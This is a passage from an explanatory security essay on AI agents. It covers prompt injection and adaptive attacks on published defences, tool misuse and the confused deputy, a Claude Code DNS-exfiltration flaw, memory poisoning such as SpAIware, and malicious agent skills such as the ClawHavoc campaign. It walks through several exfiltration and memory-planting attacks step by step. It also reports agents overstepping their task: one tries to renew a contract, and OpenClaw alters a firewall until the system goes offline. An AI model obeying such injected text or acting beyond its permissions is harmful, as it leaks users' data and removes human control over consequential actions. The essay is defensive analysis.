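When a text's tag and style disagreed, the style had more influence than the tag on how the model represented the text internally. Text that sounded like the model's own reasoning was represented as reasoning, even inside a tag that labelled it as something else. The text's position and plain statements about who wrote it had similar effects. Willison (2026) reports that when the researchers reworded attacks so that they no longer resembled the style of the role they imitated, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would see the same meaning in both versions.

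Wiley's SQL attack depended on a quotation mark, which a database can handle safely. But an attacker who imitates the style of a trusted role needs no such character and doesn't have to escape from the tag.

Willison concludes that models cannot reliably distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. The experiments support this for the models the researchers tested. The researchers predict that injection defence will remain a game of whack-a-mole "unless LLMs achieve genuine role perception". Premise 2 is therefore well supported for current models, but the evidence does not establish what a different design could do.

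### Premise 3: training, marking and filtering

Developers have tried to train models to separate instructions from data almost since the attack became public. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes work from 2022, in which researchers put tags around the user's text and fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of attacks. They report that this stopped most of the attacks they tested. OpenAI later trained models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above those from less trusted sources. Two research defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, also train models on examples of injection.

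Such defences often look excellent when first evaluated. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that the usual evaluation is too easy. Defenders tend to test against a fixed set of old attacks or a general attack program not adapted to the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works.

They tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks of this kind. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and altered the best candidates. In the search version, one language model wrote new candidates based on past attempts, while another graded each result from 1 to 10. A second version used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. A third used the target model's internals to calculate changes to the text, but they tried it on only one defence.

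| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to mark which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
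| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

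The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The numbers in different rows aren't comparable, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept each defence's original test. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model output a chosen phrase, while several other tests required a harmful tool call.

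Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary office notices and presented a harmful step as part of a company procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. MELON runs the model a second time and asks it only to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool calls as in the first run, MELON infers that the results contain an injection. An attacker who knows this can evade MELON by writing an injection that doesn't trigger those calls when the model is summarising.

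The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants collectively defeated every challenge, including all the scenarios in a selected subset where the automated search succeeded in 69%.

Most individual entries failed, though. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions worked against an undefended version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and 0.4% worked when MELON was active. These rates are compatible with the high figures in the table because the automated search got repeated tries at each scenario, while the contest figure counts every failed submission. A defence that stops 99% of messages can still fail against an attacker who sends enough of them.

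The contest figures are also noisy. In the PromptGuard challenge, attacks succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of the six models. This is more likely because different people put different amounts of effort into each challenge than because the filter helped the attackers.

One objection to the study is that it gave attackers unrealistic advantages. The search attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Someone emailing the company's assistant would see at most a reply. Nasr and colleagues respond that security research traditionally assumes an attacker who knows the design, because a secret design rarely stays secret. An attacker may also be able to rent the same model and practise on a copy of the application. The study therefore gives strong evidence that these defences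 don't guarantee protection, but it doesn't show how often a typical criminal would succeed.

It also leaves room for better training. In image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks also failed, but training against new attacks, optimised as training went on, produced meaningful robustness to the kinds of attack it covered. Similar robustness would further lower the odds of a successful attack, but it would not provide the guarantee in premise 1.

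### Attack rates in 2026

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models, and the best results have improved a lot. Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which reports that attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts on a test from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

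OpenAI published its own prompt-injection results for GPT-5.6 on 3 August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covered an agent that operates a graphical interface, and VentureBeat reported those figures.

| Test | Attacker it assumes | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan, July | Uses a set of prepared attacks, with up to 15 attempts | Opus 5: 2.0%; Meta's Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
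| Anthropic's browser test, July | Plants instructions in the pages a browser agent reads | Opus 5: 0% in 129 scenarios |
| OpenAI, direct attacks, August | An automated attacker, GPT-Red, writing in the chat | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 0.05% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks, August | Hides instructions in content that agents process | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% on average |
| Anthropic's graphical interface test, February | Makes up to 200 attempts | Opus 4.6: 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |

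The Gray Swan test covers 28 scenarios and draws on 1,130 attack patterns that work across many situations, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and with government AI institutes in the UK and US. The test represents a persistent, well-equipped attacker, but its prepared attacks are weaker than one that someone has spent days tuning to Opus 5. The 2.0% therefore does not measure what the adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study could do.

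The choice of test can reverse how models rank. On the Gray Swan test, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, with attack success rates within fifteen attempts of 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna had the lowest attack success rate at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. The tests use different scenarios and attacks, and may also give attackers different numbers of tries.

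The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition helped the attacker a lot, but less than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and extra attempts on them rarely help. A company can't work out its long-run risk from a single-attempt rate alone.

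The browser test recorded no successful attacks in its 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But attackers don't choose their methods at random, and they will look for cases the test left out.

A rate of 2.0% may be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts replies. But if an attacker sent fifteen messages to each of 1,000 assistants that can email out company files, and the benchmark rate carried over, about twenty would comply. In 2025, Anthropic's safeguards stopped 89% of attacks on Claude Opus 4 in a computer-use test. Willison made a similar point about that result, writing that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

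Recorded prompt injection attacks remain fairly rare. OWASP still ranked prompt injection first on its August list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The low count is only weak evidence that criminals still have easier methods, because victims may not realise that an email caused a leak.

### Deciding which instructions to follow

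Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would leave a problem that SQL databases don't have. An agent often needs to follow instructions it finds while working, whereas a database never needs to run an item name as a command.

For example, a company file about late orders might contain instructions for staff to include the tracking number and copy in the logistics team, and the employee would want the assistant to follow them. The supplier might ask for the reply to go to a colleague, which could be reasonable or the start of a fraud. An assistant that ignored every instruction outside the employee's own message would be safer but much less useful.

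*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents in general to a web page that loads additional code while it runs, because they learn how to use a service from its documentation and take directions from tool descriptions and add-on skills. A browser can identify the address each script came from and confine the script to a restricted area. An agent usually has poor information about where an instruction came from, and the main limit on that instruction's authority is the agent's training, which works only some of the time.

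A system therefore has to identify the instructions in a document and then decide whether their author has the right to give them. Perfectly separating instructions from data would solve only the first problem.

It would also not protect against harmful data that contains no instruction. If a supplier's message gives a false account number and the employee asks the assistant to fill in a payment form, the false number ends up in the tool call. A parameterised query has the same limitation, so SQL offers no model for this part of the problem.

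### Why the conclusion is a conjecture

The premises make David C's conclusion plausible but don't prove it. He writes only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it a conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model. Schneier goes further and says "we know" that prevention is impossible in the general case, which is more certainty than the evidence here supports.

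Premise 2 describes current models, and premise 3 generalises from defences that have failed so far. The failure of twelve defences does not rule out another that works. A proof of impossibility would need a precise definition of what it means for a model to separate instructions from data, and an argument that no useful model could satisfy it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists two open questions: how to define this separation, and whether it is practical to build a model that achieves it.

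Anyone trying to prove that a defence works would face the same difficulty. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in testing doesn't show that it is secure. So even if attack success rates keep falling, developers may not be able to tell whether they have fixed the flaw or just run out of ideas for attacking it.

A developer building the email assistant now has no guarantee against prompt injection, which matters more than the conjecture's exact status. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can trick into using its authority for them. Developers should use ordinary code outside the model to limit what it can do. Systems such as CaMeL, which runs a model's plan through a program that enforces a policy, take this approach.

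David C also advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may show up in the logs. Logging helps less if the attacker has practised elsewhere and succeeds with the first message. He suggests that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

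## Tool misuse: permitted actions that serve an attacker

Tool misuse is an agent's use of a permitted tool for a harmful or unintended purpose. A successful prompt injection changes the model's output. In the email assistant example, the harm occurs when ordinary code acts on that output and runs the mail tool, which sends the price list to a stranger. Both the employee and the assistant have permission to open that file and send email. Classic application security handles this poorly because most access controls are designed to block actions that people don't have permission to take.

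### Why the access checks pass

Suppose the company's software makes four checks when the model outputs the call that sends the price list:

1. Authentication establishes who is making the request. The call carries the employee's valid login.
2. Authorisation establishes whether that person may open the file and use the mail tool. The employee may do both.
3. Input validation establishes whether the arguments have the right form. The recipient is a well-formed address.
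4. A malware scan examines the attachment and finds nothing harmful.

The call passes all four. An identical call would also pass if the employee had asked the assistant to send that file to that address. The two calls differ only in their purpose, which isn't one of the arguments.

An agent can also use a permitted action for the wrong purpose without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company may permit payments of that size to that vendor, but a renewal means signing a contract, which is outside the agent's task. Conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover renewals, and an employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked someone.

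Checking tool calls one at a time also fails to catch misuse that takes several steps. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language requests to clear out old items and summarise them. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them. It then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside. Every step stays "in policy", as he puts it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps. Attackers frequently split a harmful operation into steps that look harmless individually.

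### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output.

The compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file called STAT in the system directory SYSX. Tymshare had therefore given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. The incident went as follows:

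1. A customer ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler could write in SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and mistakenly uses it for someone who lacks that authority.

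Hardy considers several obvious repairs and rejects them. Refusing file names in other directories would block customers who had good reasons to use those directories. Refusing everything in SYSX would block anyone with proper access who might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would need an update whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX.

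According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare first let programs "switch hats" between the two. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the customer's authority, so a request for BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and files weren't the only resources that needed protection.

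He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer with no access to BILL could not supply a capability for it.

### How well the email assistant fits

| | Tymshare's compiler | Email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person without the authority | Customer | Stranger |
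| Authority the program has | Permission to write in SYSX | The employee's login |
| What that person supplies | A file name | A message with hidden instructions |
| What the program does | Overwrites the billing records | Sends out the price list |

The cause is much the same. Each system checks the program's permission and never considers whether the person behind the request has any.

This fix is harder to apply to a language model. Tymshare's programmers knew which file name came from the customer, because a particular part of the code handled it, and they could tie the customer's authority to that request. But the assistant's model reads the employee's request, the stranger's message and the company's files together before it calls the mail tool. David C therefore argues that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model, which is "inherently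 confusable". Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) is more optimistic and recommends capabilities for agents too.

Capabilities would help in some versions of the email task. When the employee asks the model to answer an email about a late order, the program could give the model one capability to read that order's file and another to reply to the sender. The model could not then open the price list, even if the hidden text persuaded it to try.

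But if the employee wants the assistant to compare a supplier's quote with the price list and then reply, the model needs both capabilities, and hidden text in the quote could lead it to copy the price list into the reply. Hardy's compiler could safely hold two capabilities because its fixed code always used the right one for each kind of output, whereas a model decides how to use them after reading the attacker's text. Capabilities therefore limit what a confused model can do without preventing the confusion.

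David C also relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the assistant could no longer search the company's files once it had opened the stranger's message. This works well for tasks that the company would let the outsider do alone, such as checking the status of their own order on a website, but not for comparing a quote with confidential prices that the supplier has no right to see.

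### Three neighbouring risks

An agent with excessive agency can do more than its task requires. Suppose the company installs a ready-made mail connector that can also delete messages and create forwarding rules, neither of which the assistant needs. The fault exists from installation, even if nobody attacks. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends giving a model as few tools as possible and applying least privilege to each of them.

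Tool misuse is something an agent does, whereas excessive agency is a condition of its design. OWASP also makes this distinction, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Removing unnecessary tools limits the damage from misuse but can't prevent all of it, because an assistant that answers mail must be able to send mail. OpenAI puts both in one class for testing. This is reasonable for testers, who want to know whether a chain of permitted actions can go beyond the task, but the people who fix the system also need to know whether it has unnecessary tools.

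In identity and privilege abuse, the agent uses authority it should not hold. For example, another program might pass the assistant notes that contain an administrator's access token. If a stranger's message then led the assistant to open the finance director's mailbox with that token, the access would be wrong whatever its purpose. The company could revoke the token, and the assistant could still do its job. In the price list case, revoking the employee's login would stop both the attack and the assistant's legitimate work.

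Sotiropoulos describes a similar case with a coding assistant that has a powerful token for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker then gets that agent to delete a private project or make it public. Sotiropoulos calls the agent a confused deputy, so people use the term both for authority that an agent properly holds and for authority it acquired by accident.

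Unexpected code execution occurs when an agent writes or runs unsafe code. Suppose the company adds a tool that runs short programs so the model can total the figures in suppliers' spreadsheets. A hidden instruction in a spreadsheet might lead the model to write a program that copies files from the server. Sotiropoulos gives the example of Auto-GPT, an agent that read an attacker's web page during a routine task and followed its instructions to download and run a script. The script escaped from the container, an isolated environment for running software, and ran on the host computer.

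This last category overlaps with tool misuse, since the company approved the tool that runs programs. But a code tool can do anything its environment permits, whereas a mail tool can only send mail. A company that uses a code tool therefore needs to isolate it well, even if it trusts everyone who supplies the spreadsheets.

### A secret inside a DNS lookup

A 2025 flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, falls near this boundary. Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer and normally asks for approval first, but commands on an allowlist ran without approval. One of them was ping, which tests whether another machine responds.

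To ping a machine by name, a computer first looks up the machine's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The query can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, and the owner can see the full name in it. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data as part of a name, even if ping never reaches another machine.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the attack, which had this structure:

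1. An attacker hides an instruction in a code file.
2. A developer asks Claude Code to work with the file, and the instruction enters the context window.
3. Claude Code reads another file in the project that contains secrets, such as the keys that give a program access to paid services.
4. It runs the allow-listed command with a name that includes a secret.
5. The computer looks up the name, and the secret reaches the attacker's server.

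None of these steps required approval. *Claude Code*, the Embrace The Red disclosure by the researcher who found the flaw, reports that reading project files never required permission. The researcher found the allowlist in the product's code and asked Claude which of its commands an attacker could abuse. Claude listed four that could leak data. It refused the first direct attempts to extract a secret, but an attempt that hid its purpose worked.

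The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing all four commands from the allowlist so that a person would have to approve them. Anthropic reported a fix in version 1.0.4 on 6 June. MITRE's CVE record, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes the flaw to an overly broad allowlist and rates it 7.1 out of 10. CISA assessed the flaw in August and recorded no exploitation.

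Ping was presumably on the list because people normally use it for harmless tests. But the permission let the model ping any hostname, and hostnames could carry data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a failure of least privilege, because the agent did not need constant access to every shell command with unrestricted arguments. It also identifies a failure to control where secret information could go. The fix blocked one way to send out stolen data, but a code file could still contain instructions that influenced the model.

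### The lethal trifecta

Like the email assistant, Claude Code had the whole lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Its designers may not have thought of a ping as communication. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that there are almost limitless ways to send data out, and that even a link for the user to click can be enough. Anyone who applies the trifecta has to identify these channels first, and the Claude Code case suggests that it is easy to miss one.

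Willison writes that vendors have promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that he has collected, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent to the attacker. Users who combine their own tools through MCP have no vendor to make such a fix. A tool for reading mail might come from one company and a tool for web requests from another, and neither company knows that a user has combined them.

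Restricting the email assistant to plain-text drafts would keep it from sending data to an attacker. The company could instead block its access to private data in files and the rest of the inbox.

The trifecta tests for data theft, so it misses other kinds of harm. If the assistant could delete company files but could not communicate externally, a stranger's message might lead it to erase the order records. No data would leave the company, but the damage could be worse than the theft of the price list.

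### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this deletion. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

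"Change state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. A session means work within one context window. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email agent. Its developers can remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by keeping it away from sensitive data. They can restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. The table applies both rules to versions of the company's assistant.

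| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads all mail, searches files, sends freely | Complete | A, B and C: needs supervision | A stranger obtains the price list |
| Reads all mail, can delete files, cannot send | No external communication | A, B and C: needs supervision | A stranger has the order records erased |
| Reads all mail, searches files, drafts replies for approval | Exit closed if the check works | A and B | The employee approves a draft without reading it |
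| Reads colleagues' mail only, searches files, sends freely | No untrusted content, in theory | B and C | A colleague forwards a stranger's message |
| Answers public enquiries with no private data | No private data | A and C | A stranger has it send fraudulent replies |

An agent's configuration can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with access to the internet but not to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate and gains access to the internal systems. An attacker's text may still be in the context window, but the agent can no longer send anything out. The email assistant could similarly ask a supplier for an order number while it has no access to files, then lose the mail tool before it searches them, so the employee would have to send the final answer.

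In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed the addition of state changes because it covered attacks that the trifecta missed. He then noticed a problem with the table's last combination, which Meta's diagram marks as safe. He wrote on Hacker News (simonw, 2025) that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. An exception for that pair would fix the rule but make it less simple.

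Meta could answer that any system is sensitive if a change to it would do serious harm, so such an agent does have all three properties. The company's public mailbox might then count as sensitive, because fraudulent replies from it could cost customers money. The rule would then cover these cases, but developers would have to predict every serious harm before deciding whether B applies. Meta also claims less in its text than in the diagram. It promises only to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and it lists excessive privileges and agents' own mistakes among the problems that the rule does not address.

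Deng and colleagues describe a serious mistake of this kind. A user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and restarted services without permission until nobody could reach the system. Each step seemed justified when the agent took it, and no attacker was involved. An agent that reads only trusted text passes both the trifecta test and the Rule of Two, so neither test would have revealed the risk of this outage.

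Human approval is another weak point. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. OpenAI says that approval before sending does not undo the agent's earlier access to sensitive data or stop that data from leaving by another permitted route. For instance, if the email assistant's draft appears in a window that loads images, loading an image whose address contains the price list could send the list out before the employee decides whether to approve the email.

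The Rule of Two also assumes that a new session starts without untrusted text. If the assistant saves a note about a supplier's message, a later session that loads the note contains the supplier's text even if it never opens the inbox. Meta does not specify whether saving such a note counts as a change of state.

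## Attacks through memory, third-party tools and other agents

The notes the email assistant saves can carry a supplier's text into later sessions. Companies also build agents with third-party components, such as MCP servers, and connect agents to each other. An attacker can then get text into an agent's context window through a component the company chose to trust.

### SpAIware and memory poisoning

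Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's memory or document store so that it affects later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

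The SpAIware attack of 2024 used this method against ChatGPT's app for Apple computers. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the steps:

1. A user had ChatGPT process a document or website that contained an attacker's instructions.
2. The instructions led the model to call its memory tool and save a new entry, which was itself an instruction to send out the user's conversations.
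3. The user later started a new conversation, and the app added the saved entries to the context window.
4. The model leaked the conversation through the address of an invisible image, which the app loaded from the attacker's server.

The researcher had reported the image route in April 2023. OpenAI's partial fix that December covered only the web version, and the Mac app came out later with the same flaw. In May 2024 the researcher reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security issue. He demonstrated the complete theft in June. In September OpenAI blocked the image route in the Mac app, but websites and documents could still write to memory.

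A researcher demonstrated SpAIware on a deployed product. Radware's similar demonstration, *ZombieAgent*, used a shared file to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data before it answered each question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* locates the main fault in the memory store. ChatGPT presumably treated the store as a trusted record of the user's preferences, so text from third parties should never have been able to change it.

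### How far memory poisoning resembles stored cross-site scripting

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary indirect prompt injection to reflected cross-site scripting, and memory poisoning to stored cross-site scripting. In the reflected kind, the victim's own request carries the attacker's script to a website, which includes it in the page it returns. In the stored kind, the attacker submits the script once, for example in a product review. The website saves the review, and the script runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page that shows it.

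Memory poisoning resembles stored cross-site scripting in its timing, since the harm can occur long after the attacker has left. The comparison is less helpful for finding a fix. A website can encode a review so that browsers display any script in it as plain text instead of running it, and readers lose nothing because a review doesn't need to run code. But a saved memory is only useful if it influences the model, and a false preference about invoices looks just like a real one.

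Attackers can also plant false facts or preferences instead of instructions. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 486 laboratory cases for *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, each with an attacker's request in one session followed by a harmless request in a new one. Across five models, the attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time on average. The success rate was 73.6% for planting a false fact, 35.5% for changing the agent's actions and 6.8% for planting a false preference.

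Cleaning up is also harder. A browser runs a stored script exactly as the attacker wrote it, so a website can usually end the attack by deleting the review. Memory systems may summarise the attacker's text or merge it with other notes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents that acted on planted text sometimes saved a record of what they had done. This created new entries that had the same effect and that deleting the original note would not have removed. With the A-MEM memory system, about 40% of later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved some of these new entries.

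### A test of five memory systems

Yang and colleagues tested how long a single planted text would keep influencing an agent. They gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task ran in a separate session that began with an empty context window, to which the software added whatever the memory system retrieved. The attacker's text appeared once, at the end of a tool result in the first session, so it could affect later sessions only through memory.

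The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences, each limited to one type of task. An attack counts as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. For the last column, another model repeatedly rewrote the text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Success with plain text | Success with optimised text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
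| A-MEM | Linked notes | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and their relations | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 14.5% | 39.8% |

With A-MEM, the plain text worked immediately in only 25.3% of runs, so an agent that ignores an injection at first may still act on it later. The systems differed mostly in what they retrieved. Graphiti stored the planted text in almost every run, but its searches return facts about relations and often left that text out. It retrieved planted content in 33% of later sessions, against 90% for A-MEM. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and in 39% of runs the planted text never reached its memory.

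These rates probably overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for months. The agents in the table started with empty memories, so the planted text had little competition. In another test, the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and then mixed all four types of task. The agents followed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and never with Letta. But the sequences averaged about 22 sessions, and with Memora the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of sequences. The low per-session rate fits the criticism in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) that an earlier attack's injection rate of over 95% came largely from idealised settings.

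Studies differ on how easily an outsider can get text into memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested documents designed to plant false memories that would cause harmful actions. GPT-5.5 saved the false memories in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Across six models, the complete attack succeeded on 3.0% to 66.0% of later requests related to the false memory, and on no more than 5.0% of unrelated ones. On the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, 24 of 25 attacks planted the memory on each site. The researchers had selected attacks that already worked, so this result confirms that live products are vulnerable but is weak evidence of the usual success rate.

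Gadgil and colleagues studied the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which keep long-term instructions in ordinary files. Outside text rarely got these agents to overwrite the files, perhaps because the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. When the researchers put malicious text directly into the files, it influenced later sessions. The two studies are compatible, because saving a note through a memory tool is routine for a chat assistant, while rewriting an instruction file is a more conspicuous action for a coding agent.

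Convenient memory features can make an agent easier to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the agent Hermes was much easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes has a permissive policy on what to save and automatically loads its saved memory at the start of every session.

Criminals have also used memory poisoning. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Snyk about malicious add-ons that changed agents' memory files so the attack would persist. Users had installed the add-ons themselves, so the attackers did not have to trick an agent into saving a note.

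### Tool descriptions and skills

A skill is a package of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a skill's short description when a session starts, loads the full instructions when a user's request matches the description, and then runs any code the instructions call for. An MCP server also supplies text to the agent, because the host puts the server's tool descriptions into the context window.

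This text can do harm even if none of the code is malicious. Suppose the company adds a parcel-tracking server to the email assistant. The description of its lookup tool might falsely say that the model must open the customer's latest invoice and copy it into a "reference" field. The server's program only accepts the field and returns a delivery date. The model reads the invoice with the company's own file tool and sends it to whoever runs the server. The description is in the context window even when no one asks about a parcel, so it can also influence how the model uses tools from other suppliers.

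Deng and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on OpenClaw, in which a malicious skill silently replaced a legitimate function. The user made an ordinary request and received output that the attacker controlled.

The conventional counterpart of a malicious skill is a malicious software package. An attacker uploads it to a public registry such as PyPI, which distributes Python code, often under a name close to that of a popular package. The harmful code runs when a programmer installs or imports the package. Skills have the same weakness, because people install a stranger's work on the basis of its name and apparent popularity. Some attackers have reused code from malicious packages in skills. Guo and colleagues found a PyPI package containing a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and a skill called math-calculator containing a functionally identical program.

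A malicious package does its damage through code, which a scanner can compare with known malware or run in isolation. A malicious skill can also do damage through written instructions, whose effect depends on the model that reads them. Guo and colleagues generated thousands of malicious skills and ran them with a real coding agent. Attacks in code worked 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for attacks that relied on written instructions.

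Written attacks were less reliable but left fewer traces for a scanner to find. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, ranked near the top when the researchers scored it only on malicious skills found in public, but it caught 21.6% on their full collection, most of which they had generated.

A programmer can also lock a project to a reviewed version of a package. But a remote MCP server sends its tool descriptions when the host connects, so its owner can change them after the company has approved them.

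### The ClawHavoc campaign

In late January 2026 the firm Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. On 1 February it disclosed a coordinated campaign, now known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. Once installed, the skills delivered programs that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to paid AI services. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

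ClawHavoc affected a real marketplace, but ordinary malware carried out the thefts, so it is not a case of harm through text alone. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub. In 86.3% of them, the instructions listed a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. Two accounts published 81% of the skills, so the sample mostly reflects a few large campaigns.

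Only twelve of the skills (1.7%) targeted the agent itself. One began with a mandatory policy that restricted the agent to giving a fixed reply and running the skill's commands. Purely textual attacks therefore seem rare so far, but scanners are worst at finding them, so their true share could be higher.

### How common malicious skills are

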